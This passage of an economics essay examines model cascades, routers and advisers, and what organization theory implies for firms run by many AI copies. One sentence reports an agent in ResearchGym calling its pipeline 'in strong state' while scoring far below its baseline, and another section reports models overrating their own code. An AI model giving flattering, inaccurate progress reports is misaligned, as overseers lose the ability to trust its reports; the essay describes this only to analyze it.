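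### When is it worth trying the small model first?

Suppose a small model costs 1 per task and solves 80 percent of tasks, while a large model costs 10 and solves all of them. Handing over a task costs another 2, because the large model has to read what the small one tried. If the small model tries every task first, a fifth of them go on to the large model, and each of those costs an extra 12. The average cost is then 1 + 0.2 × 12 = 3.4 per task, compared with 10 if the large model did every task. The large model handles a fifth of the tasks, but its work and the handovers account for about 70 percent of the spending.

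If the small model solves a share p of tasks, the average cost is 1 + 12(1 − p), which is below 10 when p is above 25 percent. More generally, if the small model costs S, the large one L and a handover H, escalation is cheaper than sending every task to the large model when p is above (S + H)/(L + H). Below that point, the failed attempts and handovers cost more than the successful attempts save.

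At Anthropic's prices the threshold is even lower. On the task described above, Fable would also have to read Haiku's failed attempt of 2,000 tokens, which costs 1.6 cents. Escalation then saves money if Haiku solves more than about 10 percent of such tasks. But if Haiku left a log of 50,000 tokens, reading it would cost 40 cents, so it would be cheaper for Fable to ignore the log and start again for 16 cents.

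### Cascades and routers

Engineers call this arrangement a cascade. Lingjiao Chen, Matei Zaharia and James Zou built an early one, FrugalGPT, in 2023. A small scoring model graded each answer from a cheap language model, and the system called a more expensive model if the grade was too low. *Smart Model Routing for Order-of-Magnitude LLM Cost Reduction* (2026) says that FrugalGPT matched the best single model's accuracy while costing up to 98 percent less, and that in one case study it matched GPT-4 at a fifth of the cost. Accepting every cheap answer would also have saved money, but FrugalGPT maintained accuracy because its scorer could identify which cheap answers were good enough.

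In the tests reported in *Is Escalation Worth It?* (Bouchard, 2026), hierarchy returned but stopped at two layers. Bouchard held the budget fixed and measured how much accuracy improved, using eight models, from the small Llama 3.1-8B to GPT-4o and MiniMax-M2.7, on five sets of questions in mathematics, programming and general knowledge. Two-model cascades were on average 2.1 to 8.2 percentage points more accurate than the best single model the same budget could buy. Allowing three, four or five models improved average accuracy in only 17 of 135 comparisons, and never by more than 0.43 points.

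One reason is that Garicano's workers always know when they are stuck, while a cascade relies on a confidence score. In Bouchard's two-model cascades, the scores ranked a right answer above a wrong one only 63 to 80 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. When Bouchard simulated scores that were right 90 percent of the time, a third model added 0.4 to 1.1 points on four of the five sets. The gain disappeared when the simulated scores largely reflected how hard a question was for every model. Such scores send the next model many questions that it also gets wrong, so the extra layer increases the cost but produces few additional correct answers.

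A router chooses a model before any model has tried the task. In the example, a perfect router would cost 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 10 = 2.8 per task, less than the cascade's 3.4, because it avoids failed attempts and handovers. Routing is the AI counterpart of the screening that Carmona and Laohakunakorn describe, and both work only if the prediction costs little. *LLMs Encode Their Failures* (2026) predicts success from a model's internal activity before the model has written anything. Using these predictions to route between a small mathematics model and a larger general one matched the larger model's accuracy of 91.2 percent at 17 percent lower cost.

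### Buying advice instead of an answer

When a cascade escalates a task, the large model redoes the whole task. *Pay for Hints, Not Answers* (2026) notes that this limits the savings if the small model often fails, and proposes requesting only a hint from the large one. Help works the same way in Garicano's model, where the helper only explains the solution.

Anthropic's *The advisor strategy* (2026) describes a commercial version in which a cheaper model does all the work but consults a stronger one about decisions it can't resolve. The advice is typically only 400 to 700 tokens long. On BrowseComp, a test of web research, Haiku 4.5 scored 41.2 percent with advice from Opus 4.6 and 19.7 percent alone. With an adviser, Sonnet 4.6, a mid-sized model, scored 2.7 percentage points higher on a coding test and cost 11.9 percent less per task. But Anthropic turned off Sonnet's extended reasoning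 when it had an adviser and left it on when it worked alone, which could explain some or all of the saving.

Sowietzki, Holter and colleagues (2026), in *Ask Your Advisor*, compared advice with cascades and routers, using a small and a large Gemini model. In their system, ARIA, a separate controller, rather than the small model, decides whether to call the adviser. It makes this decision at set points, such as before each step or when progress stalls, based on how far the work has got, whether the last output contained an error and whether the adviser has already helped. It learns from practice tasks when advice is worth its cost. The table shows the results on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software problems.

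| | Problems solved | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Small model alone | 18% | $11.48 |
| Large model alone | 62% | $45.90 |
| Cascade (FrugalGPT) | 31% | $22.61 |
| Router (RouteLLM) | 30% | $25.03 |
| Small model with advice timed by ARIA | 48% | $22.09 |

The threshold from the earlier example helps explain the cascade's poor result. The small model costs a quarter as much as the large one, so it would have to solve more than 25 percent of problems for a full cascade to save money, even if handovers were free. It solved 18 percent. Passing every failure to the large model would have cost about $49, more than using the large model from the start. The cascade in the table was cheaper only because it left many failures with the small model.

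With ARIA, each solved problem cost 28 percent less than with the small model alone and 38 percent less than with the large one. Giving about the same amount of advice at random moments led to a worse trade-off between success and cost. ARIA closed 44 percent of the gap between the two models on a set of computer administration and data tasks, and 81 percent on customer service. Each test set contained only 40 or 50 tasks, so a different selection could easily change the exact percentages.

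Developers also recommend the reverse arrangement, in which the large model gets each job first. OpenAI's *Advancing the price-performance frontier with GPT‑5.6* (2026) gives the example of a large model, Sol, that plans a software change and leaves a small one, Luna, to write and test it. Anthropic reports that Fable 5.2 can coordinate more than a thousand such subordinate agents. Unlike in management by exception, the firm pays for the large model on every job, even the easy ones. In return, the small model no longer has to recognize which jobs are too hard for it. Neither company reports how the cost compares with having a small model start each job and pass the hard ones up.

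### Can the small model tell that it has failed?

The saving in the example depends on the small model detecting its own failures. *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026) tested three leading models of the time on 100 software tasks. After one agent finished a task, another agent built on the same model reviewed the code and estimated the chance that it worked. The average estimate was 73 percent for GPT-5.2-Codex, which succeeded 35 percent of the time. The average estimate and success rate were 77 and 22 percent for Gemini 3 Pro, and 61 and 27 percent for Claude Opus 4.5.

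The reviewers' estimates also barely differed between good and bad work, which is harder to correct than overconfidence. Given one successful piece of code and one failed piece, the reviewers rated the successful one higher only 51 to 58 percent of the time, so no threshold would have sorted them well. If the estimates had only been too high, so that 73 percent reliably meant 35 percent, a firm could simply have demanded a higher estimate before accepting the work.

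Telling the reviewers to look for bugs helped somewhat. They confidently approved 45 percent of failures, down from 72 percent, while the cost of a review rose from $0.23 to $0.52. But for GPT-5.2-Codex, the new instructions lowered the estimates for good and bad code about equally. A firm could have made roughly the same adjustment for free by subtracting a fixed amount from every estimate.

Longer projects give an agent more evidence about its progress, but the agent may not use that evidence. *ResearchGym* (2026) describes an agent on a machine-learning project that wrote "Pipeline is in strong state" when its average score was about 17. The method it was supposed to improve on scored 3,395.

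Models can also consult experts too often. *Language models seek help despite guaranteed score losses in question answering* (2026) let models either answer multiple-choice questions themselves or give up points to consult an expert. Even when the deduction was so large that consulting the expert was never worthwhile, the models did so between 20 and 96 percent of the time. Some consulted the expert more often with a small deduction than with none.

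The next table shows what each kind of mistake costs in the earlier example, where the small model solves 80 percent of tasks.

| Small model's judgement | Tasks passed up | Cost per task | Tasks solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passes up exactly its failures | 20% | 3.4 | 100% |
| Also passes up a quarter of its correct answers | 40% | 5.8 | 100% |
| Misses half of its failures | 10% | 2.2 | 90% |
| Makes both mistakes | 30% | 4.6 | 90% |
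| Passes up a fifth of tasks at random | 20% | 3.4 | 84% |

Needless questions to the large model only waste money. The small model would have to send on about 69 percent of the tasks it had answered correctly before using the large model for everything became cheaper. Missed failures make the cascade look cheaper than it is, because the savings leave out the cost of wrong answers. If the small model misses half of its failures, the firm saves 7.8 per task compared with using the large model for everything, but one answer in ten is wrong. The cascade becomes the more expensive choice once a wrong answer costs the firm more than 78. Relative to the price of the model, a spelling mistake in an internal memo would rarely cost that much, but a faulty payment system easily could.

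*Knowing When to Ask for Help* (2026) turns this into a rule: the small model keeps a running estimate of its chance of success and escalates the task when the expected benefit of doing so exceeds the cost. If a wrong answer costs 40 and escalation costs 12, the model should escalate any task it has less than a 70 percent chance of getting right. An agent as overconfident as Gemini's reviewers would estimate its chance of success at 77 percent and keep the task. If the true chance were 22 percent, keeping the task would have an expected cost of about 31, compared with 12 for escalating it. The paper proves that the rule works only as well as the model's estimates.

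If a quick external test can show that the small model has failed, the firm can decide whether to escalate a task without relying on the model's own confidence. ARIA's controller, for example, uses error messages from crashed programs instead of asking the small model how confident it is. Escalation should therefore work best for tasks with quick, reliable tests, and worst for tasks such as legal advice, where a mistake may stay hidden for years.

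### What happens as prices fall

AI prices have fallen a long way. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Pricing* still listed a June 2023 version of GPT-4 at $30 per million tokens read, nearly four times the price of Claude Fable 5.2, a far better model. The table applies several price cuts to the same example to show whether a small model is still worth using once the best one is cheap.

| | Small model | Large model | Handover | Success rate needed for escalation to pay | Cost with escalation |
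|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original prices | 1 | 10 | 2 | 25% | 3.4 |
| Everything costs a tenth as much | 0.1 | 1 | 0.2 | 25% | 0.34 |
| Only the small model gets cheaper | 0.1 | 10 | 2 | 18% | 2.5 |
| Only the large model gets cheaper | 1 | 2 | 2 | 75% | 1.8 |
| Both models get cheaper, handovers don't | 0.1 | 1 | 2 | 70% | 0.7 |

If all three costs fall by the same proportion, escalation still saves 66 percent and the threshold stays at 25 percent. The hierarchy loses most of its value only if the large model's price falls toward the small one's. In the fourth row, using the large model throughout costs 2, so escalation saves 10 percent.

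The price gap between large and small models grew in 2026. When OpenAI launched GPT-5.6, Sol cost five times as much as Luna, according to the announcement that Willison (2026) quotes. In July OpenAI cut Luna's price by 80 percent and left Sol's unchanged, which made the gap 25-fold. The gap between Anthropic's largest and smallest current models was tenfold in early October, when Anthropic's *Pricing* listed Fable 5.1 at $10 and Haiku 4.5 at $1 per million tokens read. The large model's successor cost 20 percent less and the small model's cost 90 percent less, which widened the gap to 80-fold. In late November, at one of the discounted rates on OpenAI's *Flagship models*, GPT-6 Astra cost 100 times as much as GPT-6 Luna.

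The gap in cost per task can differ from the gap in price per token, since a small model may need more tokens or more attempts. Small models are also getting better. OpenAI says Luna performs about as well as the leading models of a year earlier, at roughly 6 percent of their cost per task. If the small model in the example solved 98 percent of tasks, it would pass only one in fifty to the upper layer, and the average cost would be 1.24. The upper layer would be very small unless the firm also took on harder work, which seems likely when that work has just become affordable.

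The level of prices does matter when other costs don't fall too. A handover may cause delay or take an engineer's time to maintain the system, and those costs don't fall with the price of the models. In the last row of the table, the small model must solve 70 percent of tasks before escalation is worthwhile. The loss from a wrong answer doesn't fall either. At the original prices, a cascade that missed half of the small model's failures was worth using as long as a wrong answer cost less than 78. If all three costs fall to a tenth, that limit falls to 7.8, so for more tasks the firm would do better to start with the large model.

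## What knowledge would the copies still lack?

A copy of the best AI model would not know that a shop's freezer started making a noise this morning, however much computing time it had. In Garicano's model, organizations teach solutions in advance, but nobody could have taught the copy this fact before the noise started.

Facts like this are central to a much older argument about who should make decisions. In *The Use of Knowledge in Society*, the economist Friedrich Hayek (1945) granted that a committee of well-chosen experts might have the best scientific knowledge, but thought an economy depends just as much on "knowledge of the particular circumstances of time and place." A shipper can make a living from knowing which steamers are about to sail half empty, and an estate agent from knowing about short-lived opportunities, without either knowing any theory that other people lack.

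Hayek also argued that statistics cannot convey such facts to a central planner, because compiling them means lumping together things that differ in location and quality. For example, knowing the total empty space on all steamers doesn't help a merchant who needs room on a ship leaving Lisbon on Tuesday. Hayek concluded that planners would have to leave decisions that depend on such facts to the "man on the spot."

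### Moving the knowledge or moving the decision

In *Specific and General Knowledge, and Organizational Structure*, Jensen and Meckling (1992) turned Hayek's point into a comparison of costs. They call knowledge "specific" if it is costly to transfer between people and "general" if it is cheap to transfer, with most knowledge somewhere in between. Whoever makes a decision should have the relevant knowledge, so an organization can either send the knowledge to the person with the decision rights or give the decision rights to the person with the knowledge. Because specific knowledge is costly to transfer, the organization should give decision rights to the people who have it, unless transferring the knowledge would cost less than moving the rights.

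Technology can change what knowledge the copies lack. An empty seat on tonight's flight is much like empty space on a steamer, but an airline's headquarters can know about the seat. Jensen and Meckling point out that United and American Airlines gained a major advantage from computer systems that made it cheaper to transfer knowledge about seats, prices and schedules.

Where a decision should be made also depends on what is being decided. To fill one half-empty freighter, someone has to know where it is and what it can carry. But a person deciding whether to start a business filling freighters needs to know how many sail half empty and on which routes, and a summary of many ships is more useful for that than detailed knowledge of one.

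Knowledge is transferred only when the recipient understands it well enough to act on it. Buying a physics book does not transfer the knowledge in it, which is why students pay thousands of dollars to be taught physics. Jensen and Meckling therefore count scientific knowledge as specific, meaning hard to transfer, even though it applies everywhere.

Among copies of one AI model, trained skill becomes general knowledge in Jensen and Meckling's sense, because every copy starts with it, but each copy's context remains specific knowledge. Copying probably makes context somewhat easier to transfer, since a copy that receives a note about a particular freezer already understands refrigeration. But something still has to send the note, and the other copy has to read it.

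### What it costs to pass on context

Suppose a repair company runs 1,000 copies of a model, and each produces a 50,000-token log every day. The table shows the cost of several ways of sharing that context at Claude Fable 5.2's prices ($8 per million tokens read and $40 per million written).

| | Tokens read per day | Cost per day |
|---|---|---|
| Every copy reads every other copy's log | About 50 billion | About $400,000 |
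| One central copy reads every log | 50 million | $400 |
| The central copy reads a 1,000-token summary of each log | 1 million | $48, including writing the summaries |
| The central copy sends every copy a 100-token notice | 100,000 | $0.80 |

Giving every copy all the context costs 1,000 times as much as giving it to one. The difference is a reason to collect context in one place, and $400 a day is not much for a company with 1,000 skilled workers.

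But the central copy could not process 50 million tokens at once. According to Brynjolfsson and Hitzig, the models of 2025 could process roughly 200,000 to a million tokens at a time, or up to a couple of thousand pages. A central copy with a million-token limit would have to read the logs in 50 batches, and might miss that a complaint in the third batch explains a breakdown in the fortieth. The summaries would just fit, but they leave out 98 percent of what the copies wrote.

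Leaving information out of a message can be useful. In a footnote to *What fully automated firms will look like*, Patel suggests that AI firms may want their models to keep communicating in tokens, because a narrow channel forces them to "usefully compress information into actual insight." But the copy that writes the summary has to know what its reader will need.

Jensen and Meckling explain why this is hard. After something goes wrong, it often turns out that one cheap message would have prevented it. But to send only that message, someone would have had to know beforehand that it mattered. Otherwise the organization has to send it along with many other facts, most of which nobody will ever use, so the relevant cost is that of transferring them all.

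Suppose one detail in 10,000 will matter to headquarters, and each detail takes 50 tokens to write down. Headquarters then has to read 500,000 tokens to find each useful detail. That would take a person 25 hours at 250 words a minute. Fable can read them for $4, so many facts that would take a human manager too long to read may be worth sending to an AI.

A firm can reduce the reading further by leaving the logs where they are and searching them when a question comes up. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig list such retrieval among the advances that let a central decision-maker handle more information. But a search only helps if someone thinks to make it, and a copy planning tomorrow's ice cream deliveries may have no reason to ask whether any freezer sounds odd.

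The copy in the shop may not think to report the noise either, if it doesn't know that a delivery is coming. *The Ethical Knowledge Gap* (Gogoll, 2026) describes a similar failure among people in software firms. A developer knows that part of a system keeps users' data for 72 hours after they delete it, but regards this as a technical trade-off and never mentions it to the people responsible for privacy. Identical copies would have an advantage, because each has the training to see why the fact matters. They could still miss it if one copy knows the fact while another is working on the question it bears on.

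### A headquarters that knows its branches

Brynjolfsson and Hitzig argue that AI will remove much of the reason for leaving decisions to people on the spot, because it can turn their local knowledge into data that headquarters can use. Walmart began to centralize decisions in this way before modern AI. In 1987 it started linking its stores to headquarters by satellite, and later central managers, rather than store managers, decided which items each store would stock and in what quantities. With sales data, a distant executive may now know better than the shopkeeper which customers are loyal to peppermint ice cream.

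Their model has a headquarters and two café managers. Contracts can't cover everything, so the three bargain over the income after each has put effort into the business, for example by learning what the neighbourhood likes to eat. A manager who owns her café can still earn something if the talks fail, so she has more reason to make that effort. If headquarters owns both cafés, it can run them together, which may make everyone's effort more valuable.

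Let a be the share of the value of a manager's effort that she could realize without headquarters. Let g be the factor by which running the cafés together multiplies the value of her effort. Central ownership is certain to be better if g is greater than 1 + 3a. For example, if a manager could realize 20 percent of the value on her own, central ownership is certain to be better if running the cafés together raises the value by more than 60 percent.

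The formula comes from how the model divides the income, which gives each party its average contribution over all the orders in which the three could join the business. A manager joins before headquarters in half of these orders, so owning her café adds a/2 to her reward for effort. In one sixth of them she joins just after headquarters and before the other manager, and there central ownership raises her reward from 1/6 to g/6. In the remaining third she joins last, when all the assets are already there, so ownership doesn't matter. Central ownership therefore gives her a stronger incentive if g/6 is greater than 1/6 + a/2, which simplifies to the condition above. Headquarters always has more incentive when it owns the cafés.

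The model represents Hayek's point with the assumption that a café is worthless without its manager's local knowledge, which she can't hand over. Headquarters then gains nothing from owning a café whose manager hasn't joined, so manager ownership is always better. If AI makes the knowledge transferable, joint control regains its advantage.

Headquarters must also be able to process what it receives. If it can handle only m of N cafés, the condition becomes g > (N/m) × [1 + a(N + 1)/(N − 1)]. Suppose there are 100 cafés, a is still 0.2, and joint control raises the value of effort by half (g = 1.5). Central ownership is then guaranteed to be better only if headquarters can handle at least 81 cafés. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig expect AI to raise that capacity.

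Their argument applies less directly if copies run the cafés. In the model, managers should own their cafés because ownership makes them try harder, but a copy's effort need not depend on what it could earn if talks failed. Copies might not share the firm's goals, but if they did, the case for local control would have to rest on Hayek's other points about speed and detail. The model leaves these out because it assumes that knowledge is either transferable or not, and that transfers take no time.

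Goldfarb objects that knowledge can also move from the centre to local businesses. In a franchise, much of the tacit knowledge about marketing and supply chains is at headquarters, while the local work follows a written manual. An AI with headquarters' skills could let a restaurant owner forecast demand and manage stock without a franchiser. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig accept that this can happen, but think the centre keeps its advantage wherever decisions in different places strongly affect one another.

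A copy in a shop and a copy at the centre have the same general skill, but the shop copy has its own shop's context and the central copy has some context from the other shops. Sending context out from the centre can take much less communication than sending it in, as the last row of the table shows. Hayek made a similar point about prices. If tin becomes scarce, its users can each decide how to use less of it once they know that it costs more, without knowing whether a mine closed or somebody found a new use for the metal. A central copy could likewise tell 1,000 repair copies that a part is scarce and leave each to decide which repairs can wait.

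### Can one AI absorb what every copy learns?

Patel imagines a far more centralized firm. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, sees only filtered reports and summaries of what the company does. In Patel's scenario, a central AI called "mega-Sundar" replaces him. It constantly creates specialized copies of itself and reabsorbs what they learn from every customer conversation and engineering decision they take part in.

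Patel describes three ways for the copies' knowledge to reach the central model. The copies could write summaries. They could send latent representations, the numbers a model uses internally to represent what it has read, so that nothing is lost by putting it into words. Or developers could edit the central model's weights to include a particular insight. Patel expects "approximately no miscommunication, ever again."

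The essay offers no measurements to support this, and two of its ideas are in tension. Sending internal representations should work best between exact copies, but Patel also expects the copies to be highly specialized, with different weights. The more they specialize, the less likely they are to represent things in the same way.

Earlier writers discussed the same problem for emulations, hypothetical programs that reproduce the workings of a human brain. Shulman (2010), in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, argued that competition would favour groups of related copies whose members were ready to sacrifice themselves for the group. In one arrangement Shulman proposed, each copy works for a short period before the group replaces it with a fresh copy of the same saved state, to keep the copies' loyalties from drifting.

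This would also erase whatever the copy had learned on the job. Economist Robin Hanson, who later wrote *The Age of Em* about a society of emulations, objects in Overcoming Bias' *Shulman On Superorgs* that it could greatly reduce innovation. Copies adapt to their different tasks, and there may be no easy way to merge them into one mind with all their adaptations. The copy that is best on average may be much worse at each task than a copy specialized in it. Hanson expects everyone who does a given range of tasks to be a copy of one intensively trained worker, which suggests an organization with several families of copies.

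AI developers can keep a copy's log after it finishes and train one successor on the logs of many copies, which Shulman's groups would not be able to do. In the support desk example, a worker's correction eventually becomes training data this way. A firm can therefore use a fresh copy for every job and still keep some of what the last one learned, though it loses whatever nobody recorded.

Even a central AI with an enormous budget would have to divide up its reading. Patel suggests that Google might sensibly spend $100 billion a year on computing for mega-Sundar. At Fable's price, that would pay for reading about 34 trillion tokens a day, if none of the money went to thinking about them. A model that can consider a million tokens at a time would need about 34 million sessions to read them. Mega-Sundar would then be more like a very large office than a single mind. Each copy would read a small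 part, and something would have to decide which parts to bring together. Models that can take in more at once would need fewer sessions, but they would still have to decide which of a day's facts deserved further thought.

### Acting before the report arrives

Some facts become known only when somebody acts. A repair copy learns that a bolt has rusted solid when it directs a robot to turn it. Jensen and Meckling note that people often acquire such knowledge as a by-product of work they would do anyway. The copy can report the rusted bolt afterwards, but it first has to decide whether to turn harder, and waiting for instructions may do more harm than making a slightly worse decision on its own.

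A firm also can't know for certain what customers will pay until it offers them something. Patel accepts a version of this point. However well a central AI plans, the firm needs profits and losses from outside to tell whether its plans work, and a company that grows too large may start to optimize for something customers don't want.

Other facts change before anyone can use them. Hayek described economic life as constant daily adjustment, in which one supplier steps in as soon as another fails to deliver. If half of all facts about a shop's stock go out of date within an hour, a report that takes an hour to affect a decision will be wrong half the time, while one that takes six minutes will be wrong about 7 percent of the time. A central AI that reads faster than a human headquarters can therefore take over some decisions that used to be too urgent for headquarters to make.

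Whether a report is still accurate when it arrives depends on how long it takes relative to how fast circumstances change, and AI may speed up both reporting and change. If reports arrive ten times as fast but the stock also changes ten times as fast, because other firms' AI agents are buying it, just as many reports will be out of date. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig raise the related possibility that machines will multiply the situations other machines have to deal with. They also think local decisions may be better in turbulent times, when quick reactions are especially valuable.

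Some delays have a physical minimum. Trading firms put their programs close to the exchange because milliseconds matter, and a radio signal takes minutes to reach Mars, so a rover there has to act on its own. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig give both examples, but expect such cases to make up a shrinking share of the economy as communication and AI improve. That is plausible for tasks like setting prices, where a one-second delay rarely matters, but less clear for decisions that depend on facts nobody thought to record. The way copies' tasks affect one another determines when they need a chain of command and how much delay it adds.

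### Knowledge that goes out of date

In *The Headless Firm*, Klein and Wieczorek (2026) argue that how quickly knowledge goes out of date affects the size of firms as well as who makes decisions in them. In fields where knowledge is stable, such as logistics and manufacturing, they expect AI to make firms larger by helping managers supervise more people and reducing the information lost between layers. In fast-changing fields such as medicine, law and software, they expect large firms to break up.

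They reason that a large firm has to keep updating its internal tools, and each update may affect others. An outside specialist can spread the work over many clients. If keeping a legal research agent current costs $200,000 a year, a firm with its own agent pays the full amount, while a specialist with 200 clients needs only $1,000 from each. Klein and Wieczorek also cite research in which training one model on very different tasks made it worse at some of them, which supports Hanson's doubts about merging.

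They expect specialized agents to work together through a shared protocol, a common set of rules for exchanging requests and results. Linking every pair of 100 agents takes 4,950 connections, while linking each agent to the protocol takes 100. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig use much the same arithmetic to argue for a headquarters, but the saving comes from the common point of connection, which doesn't require central control over what the agents do.

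Fast-changing knowledge is a weaker argument for small firms than it seems, because much of what the examples describe is general knowledge. A new medical guideline is the same for every hospital, and a firm can update all its copies at once. The cost of updating also gives specialists a reason to grow, because they can spread it over more clients. A specialist with 20,000 clients would need only $10 from each to cover it. Each specialty could then end up with a few very large suppliers.

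Klein and Wieczorek have a better argument when they turn to context. An agent that handles one company's contracts learns which clauses delay negotiations and why certain deals fail. They treat this accumulated context as the lasting advantage and the weights as a commodity. But the company that runs the shared protocol may also accumulate context, because every request passes through it. Klein and Wieczorek warn that such a company could control identity checks, the choice of supplier and prices, and so become a new centre.

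Klein and Wieczorek have not tested their predictions against data on firm sizes, and they founded a company that builds infrastructure for AI agents in business. Their prediction is most convincing where quickly changing facts also differ between clients. A single update can give every copy a new tax rule, but when a client decides this morning to walk away from a deal, only the copy handling the negotiation has this information at first.

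## Would copies with the same knowledge and goals still need a centre?

Two copies at a support desk could promise the last spare laptop to different callers, even if both want what is best for the firm. A shared stock list that lets only one copy reserve each laptop would prevent this without a supervisor. A list is harder to use for decisions that depend on facts scattered among many copies, such as how many laptops to order when each copy knows only what its own callers need.

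Economists have modelled how organizations combine such facts when everyone is equally able and wants the same thing. Any hierarchy that appears in these models cannot be due to scarce expertise or conflicting interests.

### Adding up a thousand reports

Radner (1993), in *The Organization of Decentralized Information Processing*, treats managers as information processors with limited capacity. The firm must combine many figures, such as demand at each sales office, before it can act. Radner judges an arrangement by how many processors it uses and how long it takes from receiving the figures to carrying out the decision.

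Each processor can add one figure per period. Several can work at once, but then somebody has to combine their subtotals, and reading a subtotal also takes a period. Baniak and Cukrowski (2010), in *Resource Allocation to Information Processing in a Firm*, restate Radner's formula for the shortest possible delay with N figures and L processors:

- Delay = ⌊N/L⌋ + ⌈log₂(L + N mod L)⌉

The brackets round the first term down and the second up, and N mod L is the remainder after dividing N by L. The first term is the time that processors spend on their own figures, and the second is mostly the time to combine the subtotals.

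Baniak and Cukrowski work through a case in which eight managers add up 40 figures. Each manager adds up five figures in the first five periods. Four of them then pass their subtotals to the other four, who add them in period six. Two of those four pass their results to the other two in period seven, and one manager computes the final total in period eight.

The table shows the formula's results for 1,024 figures. The last column counts only the periods in which processors are busy.

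| Processors | Delay in periods | Total busy time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,024 | 1,024 |
| 32 | 37 | 1,055 |
| 128 | 15 | 1,151 |
| 512 | 11 | 1,535 |

The first 31 extra processors cut the delay by 987 periods, while the next 480 cut it by only 26. More than 512 would not help, because each processor needs at least two figures to add. Free copying can't bring the delay to zero, because each round of combining can at best halve the number of subtotals, however many copies the firm runs. But the minimum delay grows slowly with the number of figures. It is 21 periods for about a million figures, only ten more than for a thousand.

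Meagher and Van Zandt (1998), in *Managerial costs for one-shot decentralized information processing*, argue that the cost of such an arrangement should depend on how long managers are busy, not on how many there are. This suits rented copies, which cost nothing while idle. Going from 32 copies to 512 raises the computing bill by 45 percent and cuts the delay by 70 percent. If the firm instead paid 512 people for all 11 periods, they would be idle for nearly three quarters of that time.

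The best networks for a single calculation are hierarchies, but Van Zandt (1994) points out in *Hierarchical computation of the resource allocation problem* that every manager in them, including the one at the top, processes the same amount of raw data. The top manager has no special knowledge and simply does the last addition. Any copy could do that step, and a different one could do it for the next calculation, so no copy has to be the permanent boss. Van Zandt also reports that when new problems keep arriving, the most efficient networks are not hierarchical.

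From the standpoint of Garicano's theory, models like Radner's have two weaknesses. First, every processor can do every operation, so the models cannot explain why people higher up know more, or why workers pass up only the problems they can't solve. This matters much less for copies, because the assumption of identical processors fits them better than it fits people. Second, the models deal with computing a total, which requires every figure, while much of a firm's work arrives as separate problems. A support desk can answer its calls without adding them up. Copies need to combine what they know only for decisions that depend on many of their facts at once, such as the laptop order.

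Radner's processors also take in one figure at a time, whereas an AI model can read many short reports in one session. If all 1,024 reports fit in a session, a single copy may be fast enough, and dividing the work would only add handovers. The formula is more useful when there is too much for one copy to read in a session.

### Why reports go to one place

*The Firm as a Communication Network* (Bolton and Dewatripont, 1994) models communication as taking time, because people must absorb what others send them. They can reduce this time by specializing in one type of information. If specializing saves more time than sharing the results takes, it is efficient for several people to work together in a firm.

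People specialize partly through practice, which copies don't need if the skill is already in their weights. But specializing can still reduce how much context copies have to read. Suppose a firm gets complaints about ten products, and a copy has to read 30,000 tokens of background on a product to understand the complaints about it. Ten copies that each take a mixed tenth of the complaints would read 3 million tokens of background in total, compared with 300,000 if each copy took one product.

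The copies then have to share what they found. If each writes a 1,000-token report, specializing is worthwhile even if all ten read one another's reports, which takes 90,000 tokens. If one copy reads them for everyone, as with the repair company's logs, that falls to 9,000. Bolton and Dewatripont similarly show that efficient networks involve centralization. An earlier version, *The Firm as a Communication Network* (1992), describes limiting who may communicate with whom as an important way to economize on communication.

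They also find that people delegate tasks to subordinates only when they are overloaded. This suggests starting with one copy and adding others only when it runs out of time or can't hold all the context. The example explains why one copy should receive all the reports, but that copy need not make every decision. It could send a combined summary back to the other nine and let each decide what to do about its own product, though this would require nine more readings.

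### Decisions based on old figures

The facts in a centre's reports change while it combines them. Van Zandt studies this with a firm that must divide a fixed amount of stock among its shops. Each shop has an ideal amount, and its costs rise with the square of the gap between that amount and what it gets. The firm does best by giving each shop its ideal amount, plus an equal share of any surplus or minus an equal share of any shortage. If two shops have ideal amounts of 30 and 50 crates and the firm has 100, the surplus is 20, so they should get 40 and 60.

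The ideal amounts keep changing, so the firm always works with old ones. In Van Zandt's model, a single office needs 4 + log₂ n periods to calculate the allocation for n shops, or 14 periods for 1,024 shops. If the firm instead creates 32 divisions of 32 shops, the centre divides the stock among the divisions, and each division divides its share among its shops. A division's calculation takes only nine periods, so it uses figures five periods newer than the single office's. The centre waits for the divisions' results and then takes another nine periods, so it divides stock among the divisions using figures 18 periods old.

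The value of fresh figures depends on how quickly needs change. If 95 percent of an unusually high or low need carries over to the next period, figures from 14 periods ago explain about 24 percent of the variation in current needs, compared with 40 percent for figures from nine periods ago and 16 percent for figures from 18 periods ago. Van Zandt finds that costs per shop are typically lower with divisions, because the gain within each division outweighs the loss at the top. With 1,024 shops, the extra work is only 128 operations on top of 3,073, or about 4 percent.

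The processors in this model share one memory, and communication between them uses no time or other resources. Van Zandt chose this assumption to show that decentralization helps because calculation takes time. Copies with the same skill, the same goals and instant access to one another's records would therefore still have a reason to leave some decisions to divisions, as long as calculation takes time. They would also keep the centre, which moves stock from divisions with too much to divisions with too little.

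*Real-Time Decentralized Information Processing and Returns to Scale* (Van Zandt and Radner, 1999) explains why duplicating a good small unit does not give a firm an equally good centre. A firm with ten markets could copy a small firm's forecasting procedure ten times, but each copy would forecast only its own market. The firm has to combine these forecasts to set a single output level, and by the time it has done so, they are older than the small firm's forecast would be. Van Zandt and Radner describe this as recent information about one market crowding out recent information about the others.

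However, delay doesn't always grow with size. A firm can use this morning's figures for some markets and last week's for others, and a figure from one market may help to predict demand in another.

### Two branches with one goal

Van Zandt and Radner deliberately ignore incentives, following team theory, which the economists Jacob Marschak and Roy Radner set out in their 1972 book, *Economic Theory of Teams*. The members of a team want the same result but observe different things, and they can share their observations only imperfectly or by spending resources. Team theorists study what each member should do with her information and what information is worth passing on.

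Suppose two branches of a shop each set a delivery fee. The best fee at each branch depends on local demand and is equally likely to be $10 or $20. Demand at one branch is independent of demand at the other. Each branch has a cost equal to the square of the gap between its fee and its best fee. Because customers compare the branches, each also has a cost equal to the square of the difference between the two fees. The table shows the two branches' combined cost under four ways of setting the fees.

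| | Best fees are the same | Best fees differ | Average cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each branch charges its own best fee | 0 | 200 | 100 |
| Both always charge $15 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Each moves a third of the way from $15 to its own best fee | 22 | 44 | 33 |
| Whoever sets the fees knows both best fees | 0 | 40 | 20 |

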